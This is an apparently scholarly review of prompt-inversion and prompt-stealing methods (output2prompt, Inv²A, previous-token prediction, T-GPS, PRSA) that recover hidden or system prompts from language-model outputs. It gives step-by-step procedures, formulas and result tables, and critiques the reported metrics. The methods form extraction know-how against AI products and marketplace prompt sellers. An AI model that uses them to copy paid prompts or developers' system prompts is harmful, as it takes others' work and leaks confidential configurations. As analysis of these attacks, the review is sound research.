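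A longer output gives more evidence, because the evidence from each token adds up:

log [P(y | q₁) / P(y | q₂)] = Σₜ log [P(yₜ | q₁, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ | q₂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

If q₁ is the true prompt, the average size of each term is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Morris and colleagues found that swapping in a synonym could shrink this divergence to almost nothing, while small differences remained among tokens the model would hardly ever choose. The theorem guarantees that two prompts produce different states but sets no minimum on how different their outputs will be. An inversion model that reads text has to rely on differences large enough to affect which words appear.

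### Learning from text alone

Zhang and colleagues built output2prompt for outsiders who see only text. It uses T5-base again, but the encoder reads outputs instead of probabilities. They collected 64 outputs for each hidden prompt, and an ordinary encoder would compare every token in all 64 with every other token, which takes a great deal of memory. They reasoned that the outputs were independent and had the encoder read each one separately:

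h = Enc(y₁) ⊕ Enc(y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ Enc(yₙ)

Here ⊕ means placing the results end to end, and the decoder generates the prompt from the combined sequence. With 16 outputs per prompt, the change cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and reduced accuracy only slightly. With one output, the change makes no difference, so output2prompt is an ordinary T5 model trained on pairs of outputs and prompts.

The training takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M in four hours on one graphics processor. Given 64 outputs from Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 21% of unseen prompts exactly and reached a Token F1 of 79.5, above the 75.7 they measured for logit-to-text. Much of this performance depends on having so many outputs.

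An inversion model also learns patterns specific to its training prompts, which makes it less accurate on other kinds of prompts. On ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, output2prompt's BLEU score fell from 56.9 to 2.5, and it recovered almost no prompts exactly, even after some fine-tuning.

A version trained on system prompts of around 200 tokens kept writing about 200 tokens regardless of the hidden prompt's length. Its reconstructions averaged 173 tokens for prompts averaging 108, and 204 tokens for prompts averaging 433. The longer prompts lost more than half their text, and presumably some of their instructions, yet the average cosine similarity was still 97.4 out of 100. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because nearly everything scores high on it.

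These weaknesses may help explain why output2prompt did so badly on marketplace prompts in the PRSA tests. The prompts were longer and more elaborate than most of its training data, and it had only one output to work from, though it was built to compare dozens.

### Inv²A and the single output

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat a single output as the normal case for user prompts. They argue that a separate model such as T5 has to learn from scratch how prompts relate to outputs, which the target model has already learned. Their method, Inv²A, uses the target model as the decoder and leaves its parameters unchanged. A trainable encoder converts the output into the kind of internal representation the target uses, and the target then generates the prompt.

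The encoder first learns to give similar representations to different outputs of the same prompt, so that chance variations in wording matter less. It then learns from outputs paired with their prompts. Ye and colleagues trained and tested Inv²A on eight collections of prompts, each with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts.

The table shows average results for recovering a prompt from one Llama 2 Chat output. "Judged similar" is the share of recovered prompts that GPT-4o rated as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompt. The last column leaves out a collection of mathematics prompts.

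| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged similar | Exact match | Exact match without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv²A | 41.8 | 65.9 | 74.5% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| output2prompt | 35.3 | 60.2 | 59.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, shown four examples | 26.8 | 51.7 | 65.4% | 4.3% | 2.6% |

Inv²A recovered 44% of the mathematics prompts exactly, far more than in any other collection. Across the other seven collections it recovered about one prompt in eighteen, so the mathematics result nearly doubles its average. The mathematics rate may be high simply because the prompts were repetitive. Two of the paper's sample prompts begin with the same sentence, "You are an AI Assistant expertise in math", which an inversion model would soon learn to write without help from the output.

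Output2prompt recovered wording better than GPT-4o, but in seven of the eight collections GPT-4o's prompts were more often judged likely to do the same job. GPT-4o judged its own prompts, so the margin may be inflated. Still, an outsider wants a prompt that works, and on that measure a general model with four examples did at least as well as a dedicated model with 15,000. Only Inv²A clearly outperformed both.

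Inv²A's advantage depends on the outsider having the target model's parameters, which rules out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models with private parameters. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the target on each collection before recording its outputs, so that it would follow those prompts closely. A seller's model will not have been fine-tuned this way. When the researchers attached the trained encoder to other models without retraining it, exact match ranged from 6.8% for a larger Llama 2 to 0.9% for Qwen2.

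Their explanation for the gains is also open to doubt. If the target's own internal representations were essential, using another model as the decoder should greatly reduce performance. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2 instead, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4. Much of the improvement over output2prompt may therefore come from replacing T5 with a large modern decoder. This suggests that the older results understate what training a better inversion model could achieve.

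### Previous-token prediction

*PTP* (previous-token prediction) goes further in making inversion a task of its own. It trains a model to predict each token from the ones after it, the reverse of an ordinary language model. Given an output, the model continues backwards into the prompt.

Nothing about probability requires text to run from left to right. The probability of a whole sequence z₁, …, zₖ can be split up in either direction:

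P(z₁, …, zₖ) = ∏ₜ P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) = ∏ₜ P(zₜ | zₜ₊₁, …, zₖ)

A perfect backward model of prompts followed by outputs would therefore give the correct probability of every possible prompt given an output. *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that backward models are workable at scale, training them with up to seven billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. It also found that they could make up questions to fit answers.

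The PTP researchers had much less data and wanted none of it to come from outside the target model, so they had the target generate it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took every token in the target's vocabulary, about 150,000 for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and had the target continue from each one until it had a sequence of up to 256 tokens. A full pass produced about 38 million tokens and took about an hour on one graphics processor. They generated new sequences for each pass, so the same starting token led to different text.
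2. They reversed each sequence. They did this after splitting the text into tokens, because reversing the letters or words first could produce different tokens.
3. They trained a new model with Qwen3-0.6B's design, but random starting parameters, to predict the next token of the reversed sequences. In the original order, that is the previous token.
4. They took 400 real prompts from ShareGPT, had the target answer each one, joined prompt and response, reversed the result and fine-tuned the model on it.
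5. To recover a hidden prompt, they reversed the tokens of its output, let the model continue, and reversed the continuation.

The outsider needs only one output, without access to the target's parameters or probabilities. The model can also suggest several prompts for the same output. The paper lists seven suggestions for a response about learning competitors' pricing strategies, and the third matches the original question word for word.

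The researchers argue that training on data generated from single tokens teaches the model how the target's text fits together when read backwards, even though nobody writes one-token prompts. They say the 400 real prompts only teach it what a prompt looks like. As evidence, they report that a model trained on the 400 prompts alone learned very little.

They tested PTP on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, using outputs from the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. For comparison, they trained output2prompt on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts, on the 400 ShareGPT prompts, and on both. They also included Li and Klabjan's search method, Reverse Prompt Engineering, which did poorly with one output.

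| Method | "Exact" | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 80.7 | 86.1 |
| output2prompt, both sets | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 | 69.9 | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| output2prompt, Instructions-2M only | 19.7 | 15.5 | 34.3 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 87.7 |
| output2prompt, ShareGPT only | 19.9 | 16.1 | 33.5 | 64.9 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 51.0 | 65.3 |

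PTP is far ahead on the first three measures, and the best version of output2prompt is slightly ahead on the other three. When the recovered prompts were run and the new outputs compared with the old ones, PTP led output2prompt on every measure, with a ROUGE-L of 71.4 against 64.2 and a cosine similarity of 88.1 against 86.2.

### What "Exact" measures

*PTP* reports an exact match rate of 64.8% from one short text, which would be extraordinary. It defines an exact match as a recovered prompt identical to the original, but the published figures cannot fit that definition. An identical prompt scores 100 on both Token F1 and BLEU, so the average of either score must be at least as high as the percentage of identical prompts, yet the "Exact" figure is higher than both averages. With 100 test prompts, the percentage should also be a whole number.

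In another experiment in the same paper, the "Exact" result is 12.39 ± 20.38. If each prompt scored either 0 or 100, an average of 12.39 would have a standard deviation of about 33 and, for 100 prompts, a standard error of about 3, so the reported 20.38 matches neither.

The Token F1 scores are also surprisingly low. The best version of output2prompt scores 69.9 on ROUGE-L but 21.0 on Token F1. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, while Token F1 normally counts shared tokens in any order, so Token F1 should not be much lower. The most likely explanation is that both "Exact" and Token F1 compare the two prompts position by position. One extra word at the beginning would then shift everything after it and ruin the score of an otherwise perfect reconstruction. Output2prompt tends to rephrase, so this would lower its scores a lot.

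On that reading, PTP put about 65% of tokens in the right place. Given the BLEU score, it recovered at most 63% of prompts word for word, and perhaps considerably fewer. That share is probably not negligible, since the paper's charts show a large group of prompts with near-perfect scores.

Even this is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results on ShareGPT, where exact recoveries were close to zero with 64 outputs. The target model may account for some of the difference. Qwen3-0.6B is very small, and its responses tend to repeat the question. Asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies, it began by advising the user to reach out to competitors to gain insights into their pricing strategies. Another response begins with what reads like the end of the user's message, as if the model were continuing the prompt instead of answering it. Outputs like these reveal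 much more about the prompt than a polished advertisement would.

The results were weaker with other targets. When the outputs came from Llama 2 7B Chat and the inversion model kept Qwen's design and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), "Exact" fell to 17 and Token F1 to 12. *PTP* acknowledges that exact recovery requires the target's tokenizer. Cosine similarity was still 84, but it can be high even when the recovered prompt is about a very different subject. For GPT-4o's response to the question about competitors' prices, the PTP model trained on Qwen suggested a prompt about pricing trends and ways to increase market share. *PTP* counts this as capturing the original's intent, which seems generous.

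Another result casts doubt on the claim that the 400 ShareGPT prompts taught the model little more than format. Fine-tuning on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts instead lowered PTP's BLEU score on ShareGPT from 63.1 to 25.8, while output2prompt scored 34.3 after training on the same kind of data. PTP seems to depend on training prompts similar to the hidden one about as much as its rivals do. If both tests used the chat version of Qwen, which the paper does not make clear, output2prompt is the better method for an outsider who has no such prompts.

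### Short prompts without slots

The prompts in the PTP experiments were about 25 to 30 tokens long. Logit-to-text and the main version of output2prompt worked with sequences of at most 64 tokens. If the token sizes on the two PromptBase listings describe the prompts, they are several times longer than the prompts in the PTP experiments. Ye and colleagues found that Inv²A's BLEU scores generally declined as prompts grew longer. A longer prompt contains more instructions, and a single output has to contain evidence of all of them.

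All of these methods also aim to recover the whole prompt that the model received, which is q in the notation above, whereas a buyer wants p. One of Ye and colleagues' test prompts asks for a function to remove an element from an array, followed by the array [2, 3, 4, 5, 6] and the element 4. Inv²A returned almost the same request with the same array and element, which is an excellent result by the paper's measures. As a template, however, it is no better than GPT-3.5's request for an advertisement for a "Mobile Phone", because nothing marks the numbers as the part to change. PTP's test doesn't check whether recovered prompts work as templates either, since it runs them without changing the input.

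System prompts are a partial exception. When Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on system prompts, the correct answer was the developer's standing text without the user's questions, so the model learned to return the reusable part. But it did so from 64 outputs, which are a very different kind of evidence from an advertisement for a phone. The researchers obtained them by asking each application for short descriptions of itself, example questions and possible uses.

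Supporters of training could reply that the slots are missing because of the training data. An inversion model learns to return whatever its examples contain, and these examples contained finished prompts. Someone could instead fill thousands of templates with inputs, run them, and train a model to return the template, with its slots intact, from an input and its output. The main obstacle is probably finding enough templates. Output2prompt and Inv²A both needed thousands of training prompts, while PRSA worked with a few dozen in each category.

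## The case that one output cannot determine the prompt

Better category factors or a better inversion model can recover only what the output reveals about the prompt. Tan and colleagues argue that an output often doesn't show how general the prompt was (its "abstraction level"). "Write a story" leaves the characters, setting and plot to the model, while a full outline specifies them, and both can lead to the same story. Someone who has only the story can't tell which details the prompt's author chose and which the model made up.

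Someone who wants a template needs to know, because the details that the model made up should change from one use to the next.

### How many prompts fit one output

Suppose a phone advertisement contains ten separate details, such as a joke about chargers and a closing question. The hidden prompt could have asked for any combination of them and left the rest to the model. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible prompts, before counting the different ways to word each one.

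*PTP* offers a general definition. In slightly simplified notation, the prompts compatible with an output y are

C(y) = {q : D(P(· | q), y) ≤ ε}

Here q is the whole text the model receives, and P(· | q) is the probability distribution over its outputs. D measures how far those outputs are from y, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as a match. By this definition, inverting an output means finding any member of the set, whether or not it is the hidden prompt.

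Lowering ε can narrow the set, but it can also remove the hidden prompt itself. One of Tan and colleagues' test prompts asks for a description of a new university course on any topic. The example output describes a course called "Future of Work: Navigating the Digital Landscape". If someone ran the same prompt again, the model might well describe a course on something else, and the hidden prompt would then fail a strict comparison with its own example.

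A prompt consisting of "Print exactly this text" and the example output passes even the strictest comparison. It can match the example better than the hidden prompt does, though it is useless as a template.

The verbatim prompt is a problem for any definition of success that rewards only reproduction. Naphade and colleagues, for example, define inferring a hidden input z as finding the one that makes the output most probable:

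z* = argmax_z P(y | z)

If z could be any text, the verbatim prompt would be an excellent answer. The recognition test excludes that answer by limiting z to a short list of paraphrased questions.

The prompts compatible with an output also include some that nobody would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have counterparts that are unintelligible to people but produce similar behaviour, even in other models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier research in which automatic searches found unintelligible prompts for a chosen output, some of which also worked on much larger models. Matching a prompt's behaviour therefore doesn't identify its text. Unintelligible prompts cause little practical difficulty, because an outsider can dismiss them on sight. It is harder to choose between readable prompts that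 a seller might have written.

### A worked example with three candidates

An outsider could use Bayes' theorem to weigh candidate prompts, multiplying each one's prior (how common such prompts are) by its likelihood (how probable it makes the example output).

The table compares three possible prompts for the phone advertisement. The first is a general template for [product], with "Mobile Phone" in the slot. The second is written only for phones and mentions the battery, the camera and customers who want to upgrade, all of which appear in the advertisement. The third is the verbatim prompt. The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

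| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General template | 100 | 1 | 100 | 38% |
| Phone-specific prompt | 5 | 30 | 150 | 58% |
| Verbatim prompt | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 4% |

The phone-specific prompt is more probable, even though general templates are 20 times as common, because it makes the advertisement's details more than 20 times as likely.

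The result for the same advertisement depends heavily on the priors. On a marketplace where almost every prompt is a reusable template, the general template's prior might be 1,000 instead of 100, and its probability would rise to 86%. On a social network where one-off prompts are as common as templates, the general template and the phone-specific prompt might each have a prior of 50, and the phone-specific prompt's probability would be 96%.

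Real likelihoods would differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. A language model has almost no chance of writing one particular 200-word advertisement from a general template, but it will nearly always copy one when told to. The verbatim prompt's prior would also be lower, because whoever wrote the prompt would have needed to have that exact advertisement already.

The same reasoning applies to a single detail. Let a be the probability that a prompt of this kind asks for the detail, and b the probability that the model includes it without being asked. If the model always obeys an explicit request, then once the detail has appeared in the output, the odds that the prompt asked for it are

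a / ((1 − a) · b)

Suppose that, before seeing the output, there is a 5% chance that the prompt asks for a particular feature. If the output is a phone advertisement that mentions battery life, and the model mentions it in half of such advertisements without being asked, the probability that the prompt asked for it is only about 10%. If the advertisement ends with a haiku, which the model adds unprompted once in a hundred times, the probability is about 84%. An outsider with access to the model can estimate how often it adds a feature unprompted by running a plain request many times and counting. Running the model doesn't reveal the initial 5% figure, which depends on what prompt writers tend to ask for.

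When it comes to the slot, the output provides no evidence at all. A template with "Mobile Phone" in its slot and a fixed prompt containing the same words give the model identical text. They therefore have identical likelihoods for every possible output:

P(y | template filled with "Mobile Phone") = P(y | fixed prompt with the same words)

If a general prompt and a product-specific one would both produce the same output y, even a perfect inversion model could not tell from y which was used. An outsider who recovers the general prompt from only one pair must therefore get its generality from prior knowledge, for example that the prompt's listing names a [product] slot, or that sellers rarely offer a prompt for a single product.

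### How T-GPS copies the output and drifts from the prompt

Tan and colleagues built a method that shows what happens when a search concentrates on reproducing the example. They call it T-GPS, for text gradient-based prompt stealing. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust a model to reduce its error. A "text gradient" is a written criticism that does a similar job for a prompt. T-GPS works as follows:

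1. A language model reads the example output and drafts a prompt.
2. The model runs the draft to get a new output.
3. It compares the new output with the example and writes five criticisms of the draft.
4. It writes a revised prompt in response to each criticism.
5. T-GPS scores each revision by how closely its output matches the example, using an average of METEOR, BERTScore and cosine similarity, and keeps the best four.
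6. It repeats the process from step 2 with those four, up to a limit of six rounds, and returns the best prompt it has found.

With GPT-3.5, this takes about 250 requests and costs about 30 cents per prompt. The researchers tested T-GPS on 421 prompts that people had shared online, none of which had slots. The table compares T-GPS with simply asking the model what prompt would lead to the output. Each cell gives the score for the recovered prompt, then the score for its output.

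| Method | METEOR | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, GPT-3.5 | 0.157 / 0.310 | 0.023 / 0.076 | 0.189 / 0.299 |
| T-GPS, GPT-3.5 | 0.253 / 0.440 | 0.034 / 0.179 | 0.205 / 0.427 |
| T-GPS, GPT-4-turbo | 0.260 / 0.586 | 0.024 / 0.347 | 0.181 / 0.575 |

With GPT-3.5, T-GPS reached a METEOR score of 0.440 for outputs but only 0.253 for prompts. This gap is not conclusive by itself, because two long texts about the same subject will share many words, while two short instructions can mean the same thing and share few.

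The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo is better evidence. The METEOR score for outputs rose to 0.586, while the score for prompts barely changed, reaching 0.260. BLEU nearly doubled for outputs and fell for prompts, and ROUGE-L also moved in opposite directions. T-GPS uses METEOR to choose its prompts, which probably inflates its METEOR score for outputs, but it doesn't use BLEU or ROUGE-L. The stronger model seems to reproduce the example better without getting any closer to the hidden prompt.

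In the university course example, T-GPS returned a prompt that opens with the title "Future of Work: Navigating the Digital Landscape" and then describes that course. It reads more like part of the output than a request for a new course. The hidden prompt could produce a course on marine biology or medieval law, but the recovered prompt is likely to produce the same course every time. The recovered prompt has lost generality even though the hidden prompt had no slots.

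In another case, the hidden prompt asked for the "name and function of each player in Los Angeles Lakers in 2021". The first draft asked for a basketball team's roster, with attention to positions, skills and contributions. The first criticism was that the draft didn't mention a mix of veterans and young players. Later criticisms were that it didn't call for depth and versatility, or give the exact number of players and their positions. Each criticism led to added detail that wasn't in the hidden prompt.

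T-GPS tends to add detail because its criticisms come from comparing outputs. Copying something from the example into the prompt usually makes the next output more like the example, so T-GPS keeps the revision. It doesn't penalize details that make the prompt less reusable, because it never runs the prompt on any other input. The search therefore tends to move towards the verbatim prompt, although it may stop well short of it.

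Tan and colleagues also print some of their best and worst recoveries, judged by METEOR scores for the prompts. One of the best is a request for a business plan for a platform that connects freelancers with companies. The original prompt listed the sections to include, such as the target market and pricing strategy, and the output used them as headings. The recovered prompt scored 0.833 and its output scored 0.432. Even here, T-GPS added the platform's name, Freelance Connect, which the model had made up when answering the original prompt.

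One of the worst cases has a hidden prompt that reads, in full, "You help and buld a Perfect story". T-GPS returned a long request for a legend about a girl called Lily and her "picturesque village nestled between rolling hills and lush forests", a phrase taken from the example. The recovered prompt scored only 0.046, but its output scored 0.619, well above the business plan's. If an outsider judged the two reconstructions by how well they reproduced their examples, the story prompt would look better. The researchers chose these cases because they were extreme, so the reversal may be unusual, but the outsider would not know when it had happened.

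Leaving details out is not a safe rule either. One user had asked for a five-minute comedy routine about Putin, Russia and Ukraine, aimed at Russians who were tired of propaganda, with familiar cultural references and recent news. One reconstruction was a single line asking for a routine making fun of Putin and Russian politics, which lost most of the instructions. T-GPS performed better relative to the other methods as hidden prompts got longer, presumably because long prompts contain many of the details in their outputs. An outsider needs to know how detailed the hidden prompt was to decide how much detail to keep. The conference's reviewers noted, in comments published with the paper, that the paper offers no technical solution to this problem.

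### How much information the output contains

Yang and colleagues use mutual information to explain when PRSA works. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden prompt P and an output Y, when the outsider already knows the input X, it is

I(P; Y | X) = H(P | X) − H(P | X, Y)

where H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the 1,024 prompts for the phone advertisement were equally likely to begin with, the outsider would start with 10 bits of uncertainty. An output that settled six of the ten details would provide 6 bits and leave 16 possible prompts. The chance of choosing the right one would be 1 in 16, however good the method.

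Yang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between hidden prompts and their outputs, and found that it tended to be higher when PRSA succeeded than when it failed. When they added the descriptions PRSA writes for each category factor, such as the output's tone and structure, both the estimated mutual information and the number of successes rose. They conclude that these factors help PRSA capture more of the hidden prompt's characteristics.

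That conclusion needs some care. PRSA writes its descriptions by looking at the output, with the help of a list that is the same for every prompt in the category. Once the outsider has the output, a description Z of it cannot add information about which prompt produced it:

I(P; Y, Z | X) = I(P; Y | X)

The measured increase more likely means that the descriptions make information already in the output easier to detect. This would explain why PRSA does better than a plain request, but it also implies that better descriptions can't supply information the output lacks. Yang and colleagues themselves expect PRSA to struggle when an output mostly reflects the user's input, as in simple question answering.

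### Instructions that leave no trace

Some instructions apply only to certain inputs. Suppose the advertising template also contains the line "If the product is for children, add a safety warning". The line has no job to do when the product is a phone. Write p₁ for the template with this line and p₀ for the template without it. Unless the extra line happens to disturb the model's wording, the two make the phone advertisement about equally likely, so

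P(p₁ | x, y) / P(p₀ | x, y) ≈ P(p₁) / P(p₀)

If a hidden prompt for writing product advertisements has a line that adds a warning for toys, an outsider who sees only a phone advertisement learns nothing about that line. The prompt they recover could reproduce the phone advertisement perfectly, and work for laptops and kettles, but leave the warning out of an advertisement for a toy.

The hidden story in the Math application is a real example, since it appeared only when someone typed 4 in calculator mode. Yang and colleagues could try inputs on a live application, but an outsider looking at a marketplace listing has only the input the seller chose. Sellers presumably choose inputs that make their templates look best, and those inputs may not trigger every rule.

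Prohibitions are also hard to detect. One of Tan and colleagues' hidden prompts told the model to act as a Catholic priest hearing a confession. It added that the user knew the model was not a qualified spiritual adviser and that this didn't need to be taken into account, probably to prevent a disclaimer. If the instruction worked, its only trace was a missing disclaimer, which the model might have left out anyway. The paper prints four reconstructions of this prompt by different methods, and none includes the instruction.

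An output also reveals little about instructions to do what the model does by default. In the formula for a single detail, b is then 1 and the odds stay at a / (1 − a), their value before the outsider saw the output. Omitting such an instruction usually does no harm on the same model, but it could matter if the outsider moves the prompt to a model with different defaults.

### What function and category knowledge can recover

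Supporters of reconstruction can accept most of this and still reply that an outsider doesn't need the hidden prompt's exact text, because many of the compatible prompts may do the same job. *PTP* gives this some support. Most of its recovered prompts almost matched the originals and a smaller group did not, but the scores for their outputs were more consistently high. Prompts that differed from the originals often still led to similar responses.

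This answers the objection that a prompt's wording cannot be recovered, but not the argument about abstraction level, because the test never changed the input. Two prompts can produce matching outputs for one input and different outputs for another, as the verbatim prompt and the general template do for a phone and a kettle.

Category knowledge is a better reply because it provides the missing prior. If public advertising prompts often specify a tone but rarely mention batteries, an outsider has good reason to keep the chatty tone in the inferred prompt and leave out the battery. In the formula, public prompts help estimate a, and running the model helps estimate b. PRSA calculates neither, but its category factors point to the kinds of feature that a prompt is likely to specify.

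The marketplace results suggest that this helps in practice. Judged by outputs on test inputs, PRSA copied about 39% of the prompts that Yang and colleagues bought, which would be surprising if an example and its category revealed almost nothing about the template. Ambiguity therefore makes success depend on the hidden prompt resembling what people in its category normally write, but it doesn't mean that reconstruction will usually fail. That condition may be harder to meet outside marketplaces, since PRSA did much worse when Tan and colleagues tried it on their more varied collection.

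They also tried to teach open models what real prompts look like by fine-tuning them on 1,434 of the shared prompts and their outputs. The best model, Mistral 7B, improved its METEOR score for prompts from 0.111 to 0.129, still below the 0.157 that GPT-3.5 scored when simply asked. This is weak evidence against training, since the collection was small and the models were trained on each example only once, but it suggests that learning a useful prior takes more than brief training on real prompts.

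An outsider can also choose a general prompt on purpose. In the worked example, the phone-specific prompt was the most probable, but that doesn't make it the best one to use. A sensible outsider would choose the prompt with the highest expected usefulness:

p̂ = argmax_r Σₚ P(p | x, y) · U(r, p)

Here r is a prompt the outsider might use, and U(r, p) is how well r would do the job of the hidden prompt p on the inputs the outsider cares about. For someone who wants to advertise laptops, the general template is the better choice even at a probability of 38%, because a hidden prompt that was only for phones would be no use to them. This reasoning helps with the product in the slot, but less with features such as the joke about chargers, which could come from a standing instruction to be funny or could be something the model added once.

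Some outputs also leave the prompt more ambiguous than others. The short questions that PTP recovered left little room for different levels of detail, and the small model's responses often repeated the questions. A long template that produces a polished advertisement leaves much more room for such differences.

An outsider who knows a prompt's function and category can therefore recover much of a conventional template if all its instructions show in the example. An unusual instruction may be recoverable too if its effect is conspicuous, like the haiku. This knowledge helps little with an unusual rule that the example doesn't trigger, because the output contains no sign of it and other prompts in the category give no reason to expect it. Such rules may be part of what a buyer is paying for, especially if the seller added them after finding inputs on which an ordinary prompt failed.

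## Can the example's content be separated from the prompt's instructions?

An outsider who has recovered a prompt about phones can try to make it general by replacing the words that came from the example with slots, but it is hard to decide which words those are. PRSA's second phase, pruning, automates both steps. If pruning works, it matters less that one output can't show how general the hidden prompt was, because the outsider can assume it was a template and remove whatever looks specific. Yang and colleagues report that pruning improves their reconstructions considerably.

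### How the example gets into a recovered prompt

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's reconstructions mention the phone, which is in a sense correct. The researchers asked for the prompt behind an input and an output, and typing GPT-4's draft into a chatbot would produce a phone advertisement. The draft is a good answer for someone who wants that advertisement again.

The models were given both the input and the output, so they could have treated "Mobile Phone" as the replaceable part, but even explicitly telling them to avoid input-specific content did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues thought repeated rounds of correction might help, but decided against them because of the cost and because the results would depend on a very capable model. Needing a very capable model is less of an obstacle now than it was with GPT-3.5.

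Find-and-replace would fix GPT-3.5's draft, which repeats "Mobile Phone" word for word, but would miss "smartphone" in GPT-4's draft. PRSA therefore looks for words close in meaning to the input, whether or not they match it exactly.

### How PRSA's pruning phase works

Pruning starts from the recovered prompt that the generation phase has written with the help of category factors. It then proceeds as follows:

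1. A part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, picks out the nouns in the example input.
2. PRSA compares every word in the recovered prompt with each of those nouns. It uses word2vec, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, in a version trained on Google News.
3. Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 to any of the nouns go on a list of candidates, with the most similar first.
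4. PRSA masks the first word on the list by replacing it with the placeholder "{}". It then tries masking longer and longer stretches from the top of the list, up to 60% of its length.
5. The target model runs each masked prompt on the example input, and PRSA measures how similar the result is in meaning to the example output.
6. PRSA keeps the masked prompt with the highest score.

If K is the set of nouns in the input x, and v stands for a word's list of numbers, the candidates are

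R = {w in p̂ : (v_w · v_k) / (‖v_w‖ ‖v_k‖) ≥ 0.4 for at least one k in K}

Yang and colleagues call the last three steps a selective beam search. In a beam search, the best candidates so far normally determine which ones come next. Here each candidate is a longer stretch of the same ranked list, so the procedure in effect tries about five cut-off points and keeps the best. It can't mask the third word on the list without masking the second, and it never scores the prompt with nothing masked.

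With only two candidates, the 60% limit is 1.2 words, so the published procedure would mask just one of them. If "Mobile" and "Phone" were the only candidates in GPT-3.5's draft, half of the product's name would stay in the prompt. The researchers' software may handle this case differently.

### What pruning does to the smartphone draft

The input gives the nouns "Mobile" and "Phone". GPT-4's draft, the request for an advertisement for a high-end smartphone, contains the word "mobile" itself, and "smartphone" should also score highly. If PRSA masked both words wherever they occurred, the draft would read roughly like this:

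"Create a promotional advertisement for a high-end {}. Highlight the features and benefits of the {}, appealing to potential consumers looking to upgrade their {} technology."

This is better, since someone can now put a kettle in the first slot. But the result would be an advertisement for a high-end kettle, aimed at people who want to upgrade their kettle technology. The words "high-end" and "upgrade" also came from the phone, or from GPT-4's associations with phone buyers. Neither word names the phone, so Word2vec might not place them close enough to "phone" to make the list.

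Pruning also can't add anything, so after masking, the draft still lacks the colloquial language, attractive title, emoji and tags. An outsider needs the generation phase to supply them.

A 2024 preprint by Yang and colleagues prints the result of both phases for this template. (It credits the smartphone draft to GPT-4 in one place and to a commercial prompt generator in another.) The recovered prompt begins "Create copywriting for {}" and then specifies an eye-catching title, emoji, casual language and trending hashtags, the four features that the plain requests missed. Its one slot is in the right place. It also includes a "captivating intro", which the hidden template did not mention, but that would do little harm in an advertisement for another product, such as a kettle. For this template, one pair and some knowledge of the category were enough to produce a prompt a buyer could use.

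### How much pruning improves the results

To see what each phase contributed, the researchers removed one or both and compared the outputs of the hidden and recovered prompts. They used prompts from six categories: advertisements, email, ideas, music, sports and travel. The table gives average similarity scores, where 1 is the highest.

| Phases used | Meaning | Syntax | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
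| Generation and pruning | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Generation only | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pruning only | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Pruning raises similarity in meaning by 0.12 whether or not the generation phase comes first. The two phases therefore seem to solve different problems, as they do in the phone example. After generation, pruning raises similarity in syntax by only 0.03 and in structure by only 0.01. That makes sense, because an advertisement for the wrong product can still have the right kind of sentences in the right order.

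Yang and colleagues report that removing pruning lowers the score by 17.6%, but they divide the difference by the lower score. The fall from 0.80 to 0.68 is 15%. The preprint reports a much larger drop of 36.7%, calculated from the higher scores. It measured similarity in meaning with BLEU, which heavily penalises a phone advertisement when the hidden prompt produced one for a laptop.

Pruning also looks more important in the preprint's results than in the final version's. On prompts for GPT-4, a plain request scored 0.503 in meaning, the generation phase alone 0.497, pruning alone 0.690, and the two phases together 0.798. The category factors therefore improved this score only when combined with pruning, which removes the example's content.

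These large effects are good evidence that a recovered prompt can be made more general after it has been written, but weaker evidence that PRSA masks the right words. When an unpruned prompt about smartphones runs with "laptop" as its input, the model receives the names of two different products. Any placeholder may help by signalling that the new input should replace something. Masking random words would test this, as would leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a line such as "apply these instructions to the product below", but the researchers report neither comparison.

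The choice of categories probably helps too. On the prompts for GPT-3.5, PRSA averaged 0.80 for meaning in these six categories and 0.76 across all 18. The six leave out code and translation, where the input is often a program or a passage of text rather than a product or a place.

### Choosing a mask with only one known pair

The stated aim of pruning is a prompt that matches the hidden one on every input. In the notation used so far, the best set of words to mask is

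R* = argmax_R M(F(mask(p̂, R), xᵢ), yᵢ), for all i

where the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) come from different inputs to the hidden prompt. An outsider at a marketplace has only one such pair, so the search maximises something else:

M(F(mask(p̂, R), x), y)

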